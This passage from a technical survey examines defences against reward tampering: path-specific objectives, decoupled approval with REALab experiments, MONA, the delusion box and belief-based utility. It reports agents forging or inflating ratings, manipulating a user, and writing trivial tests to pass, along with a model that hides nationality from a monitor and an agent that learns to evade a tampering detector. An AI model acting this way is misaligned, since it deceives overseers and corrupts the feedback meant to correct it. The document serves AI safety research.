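How much this limitation matters depends on how often harmful influence is deliberate. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that language models that learn what each user wants could gradually shift those wants in commercially or politically valuable directions. A path-specific objective removes the incentive to do this when shifted users would give the model more reward, but it does not prevent users from drifting simply because they talk every day to a model that agrees with them.

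### When the delicate part won't come apart

The objective also assumes that an agent can work out what would happen if its action changed everything except the delicate part. Armstrong and Gorman show how this can fail in a mobile game whose operator wants to sell weapons. The game pairs a new player with a stronger opponent who has a flashy, expensive sword. The new player loses, blames his own sword and buys the flashy one, though a cheap longsword is just as good. Suppose the designers treat his ranking of the weapons as the delicate part. He learns the same thing about fighting whichever sword beats him, so the system predicts that he would buy the longsword with his original ranking, and it gains nothing by showing him the flashy one.

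In a variant of this example, the flashy weapon is a mace instead of a sword. A player who loses to the mace comes to overrate it, but he also learns how to use one. The system has no data on players who learned about maces and kept their original ranking, so it can't determine what such a player would buy. One model that fits the data predicts purchases from the player's ranking, and the design works if the system learns that model. Another model fits equally well but predicts purchases from the player's skill. A system that learns this second model keeps promoting the mace, as it would have if its objective had not been changed.

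More data may not help much, because the players who would settle the question are unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who buys the mace for its looks without ever noticing how powerful the weapons are. The system might then base its treatment of every player on this artist.

In the comments, a co-author of the criticized design agreed that side effects remain possible, and said they had renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Another commenter replied that the problem is more dangerous than a side effect, since the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the person on purpose. The mace example supports this argument, because the system chooses the mace for the extra sales. Those sales come from the changed ranking, but the system's model attributes them to something the designers left unprotected.

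Alice's assistant could make the same mistake if the designers treated her standards as delicate but not her mood. If a day of persuasion always leaves her less demanding and more cheerful, the assistant may conclude that cheerful people give tens. The designers could treat her mood as delicate too, then her knowledge, and so on, but each addition leaves the assistant fewer ways to earn credit for pleasing her.

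### What the imagined history has to contain

Even with the right division, experiments cannot generally measure a path-specific effect. Testers can observe days when the assistant works and days when it persuades, but never a day when it persuades Alice and her standards develop as if it had worked. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, except for effects over a single step, no experiment can identify these quantities without further assumptions. Designers can make such assumptions in a simulator because they wrote its rules. With a real person, they need a causal model of her, and they may be unable to observe her beliefs well enough to build one.

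The comments under Armstrong and Gorman's post describe the practical difficulty for recommender systems. A system usually has too few clicks from one user to reconstruct what that user originally thought, so it pools data from many users. Pooling blurs the difference between users' opinions before and after they saw recommendations. Training on only one post per user would preserve that difference but throw away most of the data. For a chat assistant, the equivalent would be learning about people only from their first exchange with it.

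The program must also be able to identify the person in a hypothetical world that nobody will observe. Suppose the safe policy sorts Alice's post but answers none of it. After a year of unanswered letters, she might have sold the business, and the buyer might have taken over her email account. If the program identifies Alice by her account, the assistant will predict the buyer's standards and follow them. The locating assumption has then failed, even though the account still belongs to Alice in the real world. A path-specific objective can avoid a long divergence from the real world by starting a new forecast from the present state at each decision, but each forecast then includes any changes the assistant has already caused.

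Finally, somebody has to choose the safe policy, and that choice can determine what the agent does. In the rocks and diamonds world, choosing the policy that visits the user leads the agent to gather diamonds. Standing still looks at least as safe, but under that policy the user would never have corrected the reward function, so the counterfactual function would still reward rocks and the agent would gather them.

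### Corrections that would not have happened

That agent would gather rocks even if it met the user on the way and she corrected the real reward function. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a counterfactual reward function may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$.

This kind of scoring is most likely to miss corrections that the agent's own behaviour provokes. Suppose Alice finds that her assistant has been signing letters to her bank "Cheers", and she adds a rule against it to the scoring program. If the assistant had followed a safe policy of only sorting her post, it would not have written those letters and she would not have added the rule. Her objection is therefore not part of the function the assistant is maximizing, even if it understands that she objects.

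Everitt and colleagues reply with the same combination they propose for direct learning, in which the agent does not resist changes to the process that produces its reward function. Alice could then switch the agent to the currently implemented reward function, which now includes her rule. But she would first have to realize that her ordinary corrections aren't working, and by switching she would lose the benefit of an assistant that plans for changes in her standards.

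The designers could instead choose a safe policy that does more, such as drafting letters and showing them to Alice, so that she would have had a chance to object. But the more the safe policy does, the more it influences her, and the harder it is to argue that it would have left her unaltered.

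## Decoupled approval: learning from ratings of actions not taken

A counterfactual reward function depends on a forecast of what Alice would have wanted in a history that never takes place. *Decoupled approval*, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, asks the real Alice. Each day the assistant takes one action, asks her to rate another that it picked separately, and learns only from that rating. If persuading her makes her more generous, the extra points go to whichever action it asked about, so they don't favour persuasion.

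### Approval that already looks ahead

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent receives reward for the current state and must work out for itself how to get more later. In decoupled approval, the person looks ahead instead. Her approval $\delta(s,a)$ measures how desirable she judges action $a$ to be in state $s$, taking its later consequences into account. Alice might give a 6 to a morning of filing that does nothing for her today but will save her a week in April. Her ratings only need to rank the actions correctly.

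Since the rating already accounts for an action's future consequences, the agent picks the action with the highest expected approval at each step and ignores later ratings. This is called *myopic optimization*.

Myopic optimization alone removes one motive for tampering. An assistant optimizing the whole week's ratings could spend Monday getting Alice's password to forge her ratings from Tuesday onwards. A myopic assistant gets no credit on Monday for Tuesday's forgeries. But it will still persuade her today if that raises today's rating.

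### Separating the question from the action

Uesato and colleagues explain their method by comparing it with an impractical one, in which the assistant describes each proposed action to Alice and waits for her rating before acting. Persuasion can't inflate its own rating, because she gives the rating before the persuasion starts, but she has to be available at every step. Decoupled approval has a similar effect and lets her answer later.

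The main version uses a *policy gradient*, a standard way of training neural networks to act. The policy $\pi_\theta$ gives each action a probability that depends on a set of adjustable numbers $\theta$. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It observes the state $s$.
2. It draws an action $a$ from $\pi_\theta$ and, independently, a query $k$ from the same policy.
3. It carries out $a$, which leads to a new state $s'$.
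4. It receives a rating $\tilde d$ of the query $k$, including any corruption present in $s'$.
5. It changes $\theta$ to $\theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$.

Here $\alpha$ is a small step size, and moving $\theta$ in the direction of the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ makes $k$ more likely. The higher the rating, the more the update favours $k$. If the query were always the action taken, this would be ordinary learning from approval.

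The method can't handle every kind of corruption. If tampering replaced every rating with the same constant, for example, no algorithm could learn from the ratings. Uesato and colleagues therefore assume that corruption adds the offset $c_{s'}$ described earlier to each rating, and that the offset doesn't depend on what the assistant asked.

Under this assumption, the corruption cancels out on average. The expected update is

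$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

The last term is a product of two separate averages because $c_{s'}$ depends on the action, and the algorithm drew the query independently of the action. The second of these averages is zero:

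$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(k \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(k \mid s)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so a bonus that pushes every action up equally can't make any of them more likely. The agent therefore gets the same update it would have received from honest ratings. In ordinary approval learning, the action queried is the action taken, so the last term doesn't split, and the bonus rewards whichever action caused it.

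The proof applies to the average update. Each individual update still contains the bonus, which acts as noise and can slow learning. Uesato and colleagues also prove that the average update never lowers true approval if the policy is a mixture of two fixed policies, but they do not prove that a neural network will reach the best policy.

The proof doesn't require Alice to recognize tampering. She can rate each action on its ordinary merits, even if she doesn't know that some actions would interfere with her ratings.

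### Which of Alice's ratings rise

Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the assistant spends a given day persuading Alice. By her honest standards, work is worth 6 and persuasion 2.

Suppose persuasion makes her add 8 to every rating she gives that evening. A question about work then gets an average rating of $6 + 8\varepsilon$, and a question about persuasion gets $2 + 8\varepsilon$, so work is rated 4 points higher on average whatever the value of $\varepsilon$.

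Now suppose the assistant has persuaded her only that a day of its conversation is worth having. Her rating of persuasion rises by 8 and her rating of work stays at 6. The average rating of persuasion is now $2 + 8\varepsilon$, which is more than 6 once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.5. Uesato and colleagues call actions like this *self-aggrandizing*, because they raise the ratings of queries about themselves, and acknowledge that such actions break their assumption.

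The outcome then depends on the assistant's starting habits. If $\theta$ is the log-odds of persuasion, the average update is proportional to

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\big[(2 + 8\varepsilon) - 6\big] = 4\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(2\varepsilon - 1)$$

This is negative when $\varepsilon$ is below one half and positive above it. An assistant that starts out persuading Alice on 10 percent of days will tend to do it less often over time, while one that starts at 60 percent will tend to do it more often. Uesato and colleagues suspect that some guarantee still holds if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough at each step, but they leave the proof to later work. How rare the actions must be depends on the size of the boost.

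So far we have assumed that Alice recovers by the next day. If the change in her lasts, persuasion scores 10 and work scores 6 in every later step, whatever the assistant does that day. The updates then favour persuasion even when $\varepsilon$ is tiny, because the assistant needs to try it by chance only once. If $\varepsilon$ stayed at 1 percent, the chance of persuasion on at least one day in a hundred days would be about 63 percent.

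| What persuasion changes | Average rating of work | Average rating of persuasion | What the updates favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings, that evening | $6 + 8\varepsilon$ | $2 + 8\varepsilon$ | Work |
| All ratings, permanently | 14 | 10 | Work |
| Only its own rating, that evening | 6 | $2 + 8\varepsilon$ | Work, unless $\varepsilon$ is above 0.5 |
| Only its own rating, permanently | 6 | 10 | Persuasion |

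The permanent rows show the ratings after the first successful persuasion. A permanent change preserves the ranking if it affects every rating equally.

Forgery, too, defeats decoupled approval in some cases but not others. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the chance that the assistant spends the day in Alice's account, and suppose it makes the account answer "10" to that day's question, whatever the question is. This doesn't add a fixed amount, so the proof doesn't cover it. But a question about work now averages $6(1-\varepsilon) + 10\varepsilon$, and a question about forgery averages $2(1-\varepsilon) + 10\varepsilon$, so work still leads by $4(1-\varepsilon)$. The forged tens make the difference harder to detect but don't reverse it. If the account went on answering "10" forever, the assistant could learn nothing more. If it answered "10" only to questions about forgery, the assistant would be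 in the same position as with self-aggrandizing persuasion.

The honest argument about the invoices belongs in the last row of the table. After Alice checks that her tax office accepts scans, she rates scanning higher from then on, and her other ratings don't change. The assistant learns to scan, which is presumably what she wants. Unlike a frozen copy of her morning judgement, decoupled approval adapts to her new judgement, but it will also do so if the assistant has talked her into something foolish.

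### When the two draws become linked

The separation can fail even if every rating rises equally. Uesato and colleagues also built a version on *Q-learning*, in which the agent keeps a running estimate of each action's rating and mostly chooses the action with the highest estimate. They tried it on a problem with two actions, a good one with a true approval of 1 and a bad one with a true approval of 0. Taking the bad action adds 10 to the rating of whichever action is queried. At every step, the good action's expected rating is 1 higher than the bad action's, yet the agent's estimate was higher for the bad action almost all the time.

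The cause was the changing policy. While the bad action had the higher estimate, the agent mostly took it and mostly asked about it, so most questions about the bad action came when ratings were inflated. Whenever the good action's estimate moved ahead, the agent switched to taking and asking about the good action, which stopped the inflation and made that estimate promptly fall. Although the two draws were independent on any given day, they were correlated over the whole of training.

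The remedy is to make updates larger for less likely queries, which offsets differences in how often the agent asks about each action. Uesato and colleagues ran each variant 100 times from random starting estimates. The good action was ahead more than 80 percent of the time in 98 runs with the correction and in 15 runs without it. When the agent always asked about the action it had taken, this happened in none of the runs.

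### A score made of blocks

In 2020, Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval on neural networks in REALab, a simulation platform built by Kumar and colleagues. Most simulators deliver the reward through a channel that the agent can't touch. In REALab, the agent reads its feedback from the distance between two blocks in the simulated world, measured along one axis. The agent can push, carry or throw these blocks. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other shifts all later readings.

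In the task, called Unlock Door, an agent walks around a large room containing small apples worth 1 point each. Standing on a sensor unlocks a door to another room that holds a large apple worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the number on the blocks differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point. They averaged the results over two training runs with different random seeds, with 5,000 evaluation episodes.

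| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning, rated on the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval Q-learning (DA-QL) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient, rated on the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval policy gradient (DA-PG) | 6% | 13.7 |
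| Non-embedded agent | 6% | 14.8 |

The non-embedded agent learned from true rewards through a channel it could not influence. It had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6 percent is roughly the rate at which an agent moves them by accident. DA-PG matched that rate.

The switch from standard reinforcement learning to one-step approval accounts for most of the improvement. With policy gradients, the tampering rate fell from 78 to 18 percent before any decoupling. The approval agents gathered apples, but if a block was close to their route, they would throw it to get a high rating and then go back to the apples. Decoupling lowered the tampering rate further to 6 percent, a drop larger than the difference between seeds, which was under 3 percentage points for these agents. The small gain in return, from 13.4 to 13.7, is within the variation between seeds.

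The tampering detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples of tampering and honest behaviour. The agent lost reward in proportion to the detector's estimated probability of tampering, and the episode ended if that probability exceeded one half. The detector caught every episode of tampering by a standard agent it hadn't seen before. But the agent trained against it eventually learned to spin between the two blocks, nudging each a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46 percent of episodes.

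Two smaller tests had mixed results. On 1,000 randomly generated problems with 10 states and 4 actions each, DA-PG achieved more than 80 percent of the approver's return every time, while the version without decoupling did so on 35 percent. In another 3D task, Seek-Avoid, all the approval agents tampered in at most 3 percent of episodes, with or without decoupling. The researchers had trained the approver in that task to disapprove of tampering, so the task can't show how much decoupling contributes.

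In Unlock Door, the approver was a neural network, trained beforehand on the true rewards and then left unchanged. The agent could corrupt the recorded ratings but not the network's judgement. Kumar and colleagues intended the blocks to represent both kinds of corruption, with a lasting displacement standing for a lasting change in the user's preferences. A displaced block shifts the rating of every query by the same distance, so it is a fair model of an Alice who becomes more generous about everything but a poor model of one who develops a taste for one thing in particular. Uesato and colleagues say that their equal-shift assumption doesn't strictly hold in REALab, so the results go somewhat beyond the proof, but they don't test what happens when an agent changes the approver's mind about a particular action.

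### MONA keeps the short horizon and drops the separate query

The training method in *MONA*, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in January 2025, also relies on approval with foresight, but the overseer rates the action the agent actually takes. Her approval, which the agent adds to its immediate reward, is an estimate of how much the action improves later prospects, and she must not base it on what happened afterward. In a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say the aim is to train agents whose long-term plans follow strategies humans can predict, even if humans would fail to notice a bad plan.

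The method is meant to prevent *multi-step* reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to get an undeserved high score. For example, the assistant might get Alice's password on Monday to forge her ratings on Tuesday. The method isn't meant to prevent the assistant from persuading Alice before she rates the day, and without a separate query, the assistant can still gain by doing so.

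The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods received the same feedback at each step, but only ordinary reinforcement learning gave early steps credit for later rewards.

In the first environment, a language model (Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned a small reward if the tests were valid and a larger one if its program passed. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA-trained model earned less measured reward but wrote programs that did better on tests it hadn't seen. This held across ten random seeds. The setting was somewhat artificial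 because the researchers had told the model it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training.

In another environment, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only its own summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct answer, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary.

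The ordinarily trained model scored well above 0.4 while hardly ever triggering the monitor. It wrote more doubtful summaries for English applicants, who were marked for rejection in the data, than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its score fell sharply, which shows that nationality was driving its decisions. The MONA-trained model scored about 0.4 with or without this change. The monitor mattered little. Even in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, the ordinarily trained model still hid it in the tone of the summary.

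In the last environment, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent can score twice by first blocking the camera's view. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) computed rates from training data that the MONA researchers had released. Ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5 percent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 percent. MONA led to reward hacking in 0.0 percent and the intended behaviour in 99.9 percent. The MONA researchers also started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent learned to stop doing so.

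### How long a step should be

A short horizon limits what the agent can gain by planning, but how much depends on the size of a step. If a step is a whole day, as in Alice's example, the assistant can carry out an entire campaign of persuasion within it. If a step is a single email, the assistant has no reason to use this morning's email to make her more receptive to this afternoon's, though it may still flatter her in each email to raise that email's rating. *MONA* advises designers to make the step the largest unit they can evaluate accurately.

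Designers can also let the agent plan a few steps ahead. In Camera Dropbox, agents with longer horizons blocked the camera more often. But when the researchers added noise to the approval signal, the agents needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. A designer whose overseer gives noisy approval therefore has reason to lengthen the horizon, even though this makes tampering more likely.

No theorem shows that a shorter horizon always makes an agent safer. A short-sighted agent can take the first step of a hack because that step looks good for other reasons, and later be in a position to finish the hack. The researchers consider this much less dangerous than deliberate planning. In 2020, Richard Ngo raised a different doubt about myopic training, that a model may learn to plan for itself even if its training doesn't reward it for planning. *MONA* acknowledges that a model with a trained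 "character" might pursue reward hacks that its training never encouraged.

The short horizon is also a drawback when the agent's plans are good. When the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, it played a move that experts at first took for a blunder. An overseer rating that move in advance would probably have given it a low score. But MONA isn't limited to copying people. If the approval equals the return an expert would expect to get by taking over after the action, the agent provably does at least as well as the expert, because it picks the next step that the expert's estimates rank highest, which may be better than the one the expert would have picked. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and fix those systems' reward hacks.

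### Approval that waits for results

Letting an overseer see how things turn out could improve her foresight, but one variation of the loan experiment shows the danger. The researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the language model, let it make the loan decision, and used the result as approval for the summary. Although the frozen model never learned to cooperate with the agent being trained, the agent learned to sway it through the tone of the summaries, and nationality affected decisions again.

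For Alice, the equivalent would be to rate a letter only after the client had replied. The assistant would then gain by improperly pressuring the client, even if Alice would have disapproved of the letter when she read it.

*MONA* describes a range of ways for an overseer to produce approval. At the cautious end, she asks whether the action would help her finish the job herself. A less restrictive overseer asks how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without looking at what the agent does next. At the other end, she watches the whole plan play out in the real world and rates each action by the final outcome, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. Safety generally decreases along this range, while the reward the agent can find increases.

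Little is known about how well the method works when the approver is learned from data. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the perfect approver in Camera Dropbox with two small classifiers. One predicted the probability that behaviour was as intended, the other predicted the probability that it was a hack, and approval was the difference between the two. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did what was intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings were run with a single seed. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

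### Who answers, and how far ahead she can see

Decoupled approval's locating assumption is that whatever replies to the queries is the approver. In REALab this is the blocks, and for Alice's assistant it is her email account. If the assistant leaves a program there that replies in her name, the program becomes the approver, because the algorithm doesn't check who is answering. Decoupling protects against a program that adds 8 to all her answers, but not against one that adds 8 only to her answers about one action.

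The formal model also assumes that asking a question changes nothing, since the next state depends on the action $a$ and not on the query $k$. That is reasonable for a network that reads a number. But if Alice gets a daily message asking how she would rate some plan, the message may change her opinion of the plan, particularly if the assistant chooses the wording. *MONA* allows the agent to explain its action before the overseer rates it, and warns that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

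Decoupled approval also depends on Alice's foresight. Uesato and colleagues assume that the person knows the environment well enough that choosing the most approved action at each step gives the best long-run result. Their simulated approver came close to this because it had learned from the true rewards. Alice would have to judge long-run results without that help. Uesato and colleagues note that decoupling may make her task harder, since she would often have to imagine the consequences of actions that nobody took.

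She also has to predict what the assistant will do next. Suppose it proposes to move her accounts to a new system. The move is worthwhile if the assistant finishes it, but if it gives up halfway, she would be better off with the old system. Ideally, her rating would reflect how reliable the assistant is now and change as it improved. In the experiments, the approver instead assumed that the assistant would make perfect decisions from then on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that people would find it unnatural to base their feedback on the assistant's current reliability.

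The decoupled agents in REALab trained for around 100 million steps, more than any person could rate. Far fewer ratings would probably be enough, since Uesato and colleagues mention other approval-based algorithms that learned the video game Atari Bowling and simple levels of Minecraft from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

More efficient learning would not correct Alice's mistakes, however. The shift $c_{s'}$ cancels because it is the same for every query, but an error about one kind of action varies with the query, so it does not cancel. If Alice herself overrates polite letters, as the flawed copy of her judgement did, the assistant will learn to write too many of them.

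## Utility defined on the agent's own model of the world

An assistant that has broken into Alice's email account can report a 10 for any day and answer any query in her name. The program that computes its reward may be unable to detect the forgery, but the assistant knows that it wrote the message itself. A *model-based utility function* uses this knowledge by scoring what the assistant believes about the world instead of what it receives. In this case, the assistant believes that Alice would have given the day a 2.

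### The delusion box

Bill Hibbard proposed this design in response to a thought experiment that Ring and Orseau published in 2011. In it, a *delusion box* stands between an agent and the rest of its environment and can change each observation before the agent receives it. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it at every step.

Ring and Orseau argue that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent will set the box to show the maximum reward, which is 1. Let $p$ be the probability the agent assigns to having such a box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $p$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if we generously assume that a world without a box would pay the full 1. So the agent will use the box once

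$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work earns 0.6 on average, the threshold is about 0.71. The agent can pass it by exploring until it is nearly certain that the box exists.

An agent that pursues a goal has the same problem if it judges success by its observations alone. Suppose the goal loses half its value with each step of delay, and that faking the sight of success takes two steps while actually succeeding takes five. The agent will use the box once $p$ exceeds $2^{2-5}$, or one in eight. An agent that tries to predict its observations will use the box to make them predictable. Of the four kinds of agent that Ring and Orseau consider, only the one that seeks knowledge has a reason to stop using the box, because it learns little from observations it wrote itself.

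Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" backed by "arguments", not as proved theorems. They also point out that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would not be immune, because it protects its utility function from bad rewrites, while the delusion box changes only the function's inputs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) later suggested experiments with more natural delusion boxes, such as a physics simulation detailed enough for an agent to alter the light around itself.

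### Hibbard's two steps

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, starts from his own concern for his dogs. They are out of sight, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen. He judges them to be reasonably happy based on his mental model of them, not on what he currently sees or hears. He can also watch a film without being misled, because he knows its world is make-believe.

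His design for an artificial agent has two steps. First, the agent infers a model of its environment from its history $h$, which contains everything it has done and observed. A model here is a program $q$ that produces observations in response to actions, partly at random. The agent chooses the most probable one:

$$\lambda(h) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{q}\; P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

The factor $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that the program would produce these observations. For example, a program that shows 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 would produce the sequence 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The factor $\rho(q)$ is the program's prior probability, which halves with every extra bit of length, so the agent favors shorter programs.

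The second step computes utility from what goes on inside the chosen program. The program has internal variables that stand for things in the world, and many different histories $z$ of those variables may fit what the agent has seen. The agent averages over them:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z), \qquad q = \lambda(h)$$

Suppose Alice's assistant types "10" into her account, and a message reading "10" then arrives. A good model includes the fact that the account sends whatever anyone types, so the message is hardly any evidence about Alice. If the assistant thinks there is a 95 percent chance that she would rate the day a 2 and a 5 percent chance that she would rate it a 10, its utility is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.4. A program that reads only the message would assign a utility of 10.

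This works only because the history includes the assistant's actions. Without them, the forged message would look like any other. Hibbard makes the same point about his own agents. If their utility ignored their past actions, they could not take into account that they had blinded themselves.

### The price of not looking

Hibbard's argument that such an agent will avoid the delusion box rests on two small examples. The second can be pictured as a lamp in another room. Every fourth step, the lamp is set to on or off at random, and it stays that way until the next draw. The agent watches the lamp on a screen and can make the screen show anything. The agent scores 1 when its latest guess matches the real lamp and 0 otherwise.

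An agent that keeps watching can guess correctly at three steps in every four. At the step when the lamp changes at random, it is right half the time. Its average utility is therefore

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5}{4} = 0.875$$

If the agent always controls the screen, it never learns the outcome of a draw, so it guesses correctly half the time and its utility falls to 0.5. Faking the picture doesn't help, because the agent's utility depends on the variable in its model that represents the lamp.

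In the other example, the agent must name a variable that it never observes and can only work out from two others. Here, too, it guesses less accurately if it blinds itself. Hibbard's general explanation is that the agent needs accurate estimates to choose well and must keep observing to get them.

This reason for honest observation is only as strong as the agent's need for information. The agent can follow the lamp by looking once after each draw, so it would neither lose nor gain by faking the screen at the other three steps. Hibbard acknowledges an exception for deterministic worlds, where an agent with an accurate model can predict everything and places no extra value on looking. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015), he replies that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent can predict it perfectly. Even in a random universe, though, a particular task may leave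 little to chance. For example, once Alice's invoices are in a locked cabinet, her assistant has hardly any reason to keep checking that they are still there.

An agent might also escape the design by rewriting its utility function. His 2012 result on self-modification, which the later theorem about realistic agents strengthened, rules this out under three conditions:

- It discounts the future at a constant rate per step.
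- Nothing in the environment can read or change its program.
- It modifies itself only for a strict improvement.

Like the realistic agent, this agent judges every rewrite by its present utility function, so no rewrite looks better than the choices it already makes. The result holds for any utility function, model-based or not. However, the condition about the environment is strong for a program running on a computer that other people can reach.

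Hibbard says he uses "examples rather than a proof" covering some broad class to show that his agents avoid self-delusion. In both examples, the agent's actions don't affect the hidden variables, so it only has to track the world, whereas Alice's assistant can also change it.

### When the delusion is part of the state

A more general argument needs a way to separate the delusion from the rest of the world. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, split the state into an inner state $x$, such as the position on a chessboard, and a delusion $d$, which describes what the agent has done to its sensors. They call a utility function *inner-state-based* if it ignores $d$. Let $B$ be the agent's probabilities for what follows an action $a$. The expected utility of the action is then

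$$\sum_{x,d} B(x,d \mid a)\,u(x) \;=\; \sum_x B(x \mid a)\,u(x)$$

The delusion does not affect the value of the agent's actions, so the agent has no incentive to choose a delusion for its own sake. If a delusion can change utility by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$, the value of every action stays within $\varepsilon$ of what it would be without any delusion.

The theorem is almost immediate, but the counterexample shows why its condition matters. Suppose utility is "the number that the agent's reward sensor shows". This is a function of the state of the world, since the sensor is part of the world. Even an agent with a perfectly accurate model would knowingly set the sensor to its maximum. Defining utility on the world instead of on observations therefore protects against tampering only if the function refers to the right part of the world.

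Everitt and Hutter report in a footnote that Hibbard disagreed with their reading of his work. He told them privately that his utility functions were "different in spirit" from ones based on inner states, but the footnote does not give his reasons. Everitt and Hutter thought a similar argument applied to both kinds of function. Their argument still differs from Hibbard's. They show that the agent has no reason to delude itself, even in a deterministic world, whereas his examples give the agent a positive reason to keep its view clear, which can disappear in such a world.

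The agent evaluates its own utility function, so the function has to accept whatever internal representation the agent uses. This is difficult in practice if the representation is the activity of a neural network, because the designers may not know which numbers represent the chessboard.

Everitt and Hutter therefore try to have the agent learn its utility function from rewards without identifying deluded states. Their agent makes two predictions about the reward in each possible state. It bases one on its experience of what its sensor shows, and the other on its beliefs about which utility function is the true one. Tampering can make these predictions differ. If the agent fixes its sensor at the maximum, it can be sure of seeing the maximum, but its beliefs about utility don't make it sure of a maximum reward. The agent may take only actions after which the two predictions agree.

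Suppose a chess agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth 1. Not losing is worth 0 either way. Without the constraint, the agent will lose on purpose and set its sensor to 1, because it would take that reading as proof that losing is good. With the constraint, losing has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers not to lose. In a toy simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent always chose a state in which a delusion inflated its reward. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states without delusions.

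The analysis covers one action followed by one reward, and it assumes that the two predictions already agree wherever nobody has tampered. The agent could also still adopt the hypothesis that utility is whatever the sensor shows. Like Demski's "what humans labelled as building a bridge", this hypothesis fits all the evidence the agent could receive, so the designers have to exclude it beforehand or give it a very low prior probability.

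### Paying an agent for its beliefs

In 2021, Everitt and colleagues recast Hibbard's proposal as *belief-based rewards*. An agent that plans with a learned model usually keeps a summary of its history, called its *belief state* $B_t$. The belief state might be a list of probabilities for hidden facts or the internal activity of a neural network. The reward function receives the belief state instead of an observation, so the reward is $R(B_t;\Theta)$. The agent still needs observations to keep its beliefs accurate.

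In the rocks and diamonds world, the agent could fill its view with fake diamonds. But its view is undistorted at first, and it can clear the fakes later. A model trained to predict what the agent will see after clearing them has to keep track of where the real diamonds are. A reward function with access to this part of the belief state can reward only real diamonds.

The problem is that the agent may represent the same belief differently after its model changes. Suppose Alice's assistant stores its confidence that it has filed her invoices as a pair of numbers, and its reward is ten times the first number. If engineers retrain the model and the new version stores the pair in the opposite order, the same reward formula will use the wrong number.

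| What the assistant believes | Stored before retraining | Reward | Stored after retraining | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure that the invoices are filed | (0.9, 0.1) | 9 | (0.1, 0.9) | 1 |
| 10% sure that the invoices are filed | (0.1, 0.9) | 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 9 |

Nobody has changed the reward function, and the assistant's beliefs are as accurate as before. But the assistant now gets more reward by leaving the invoices unfiled.

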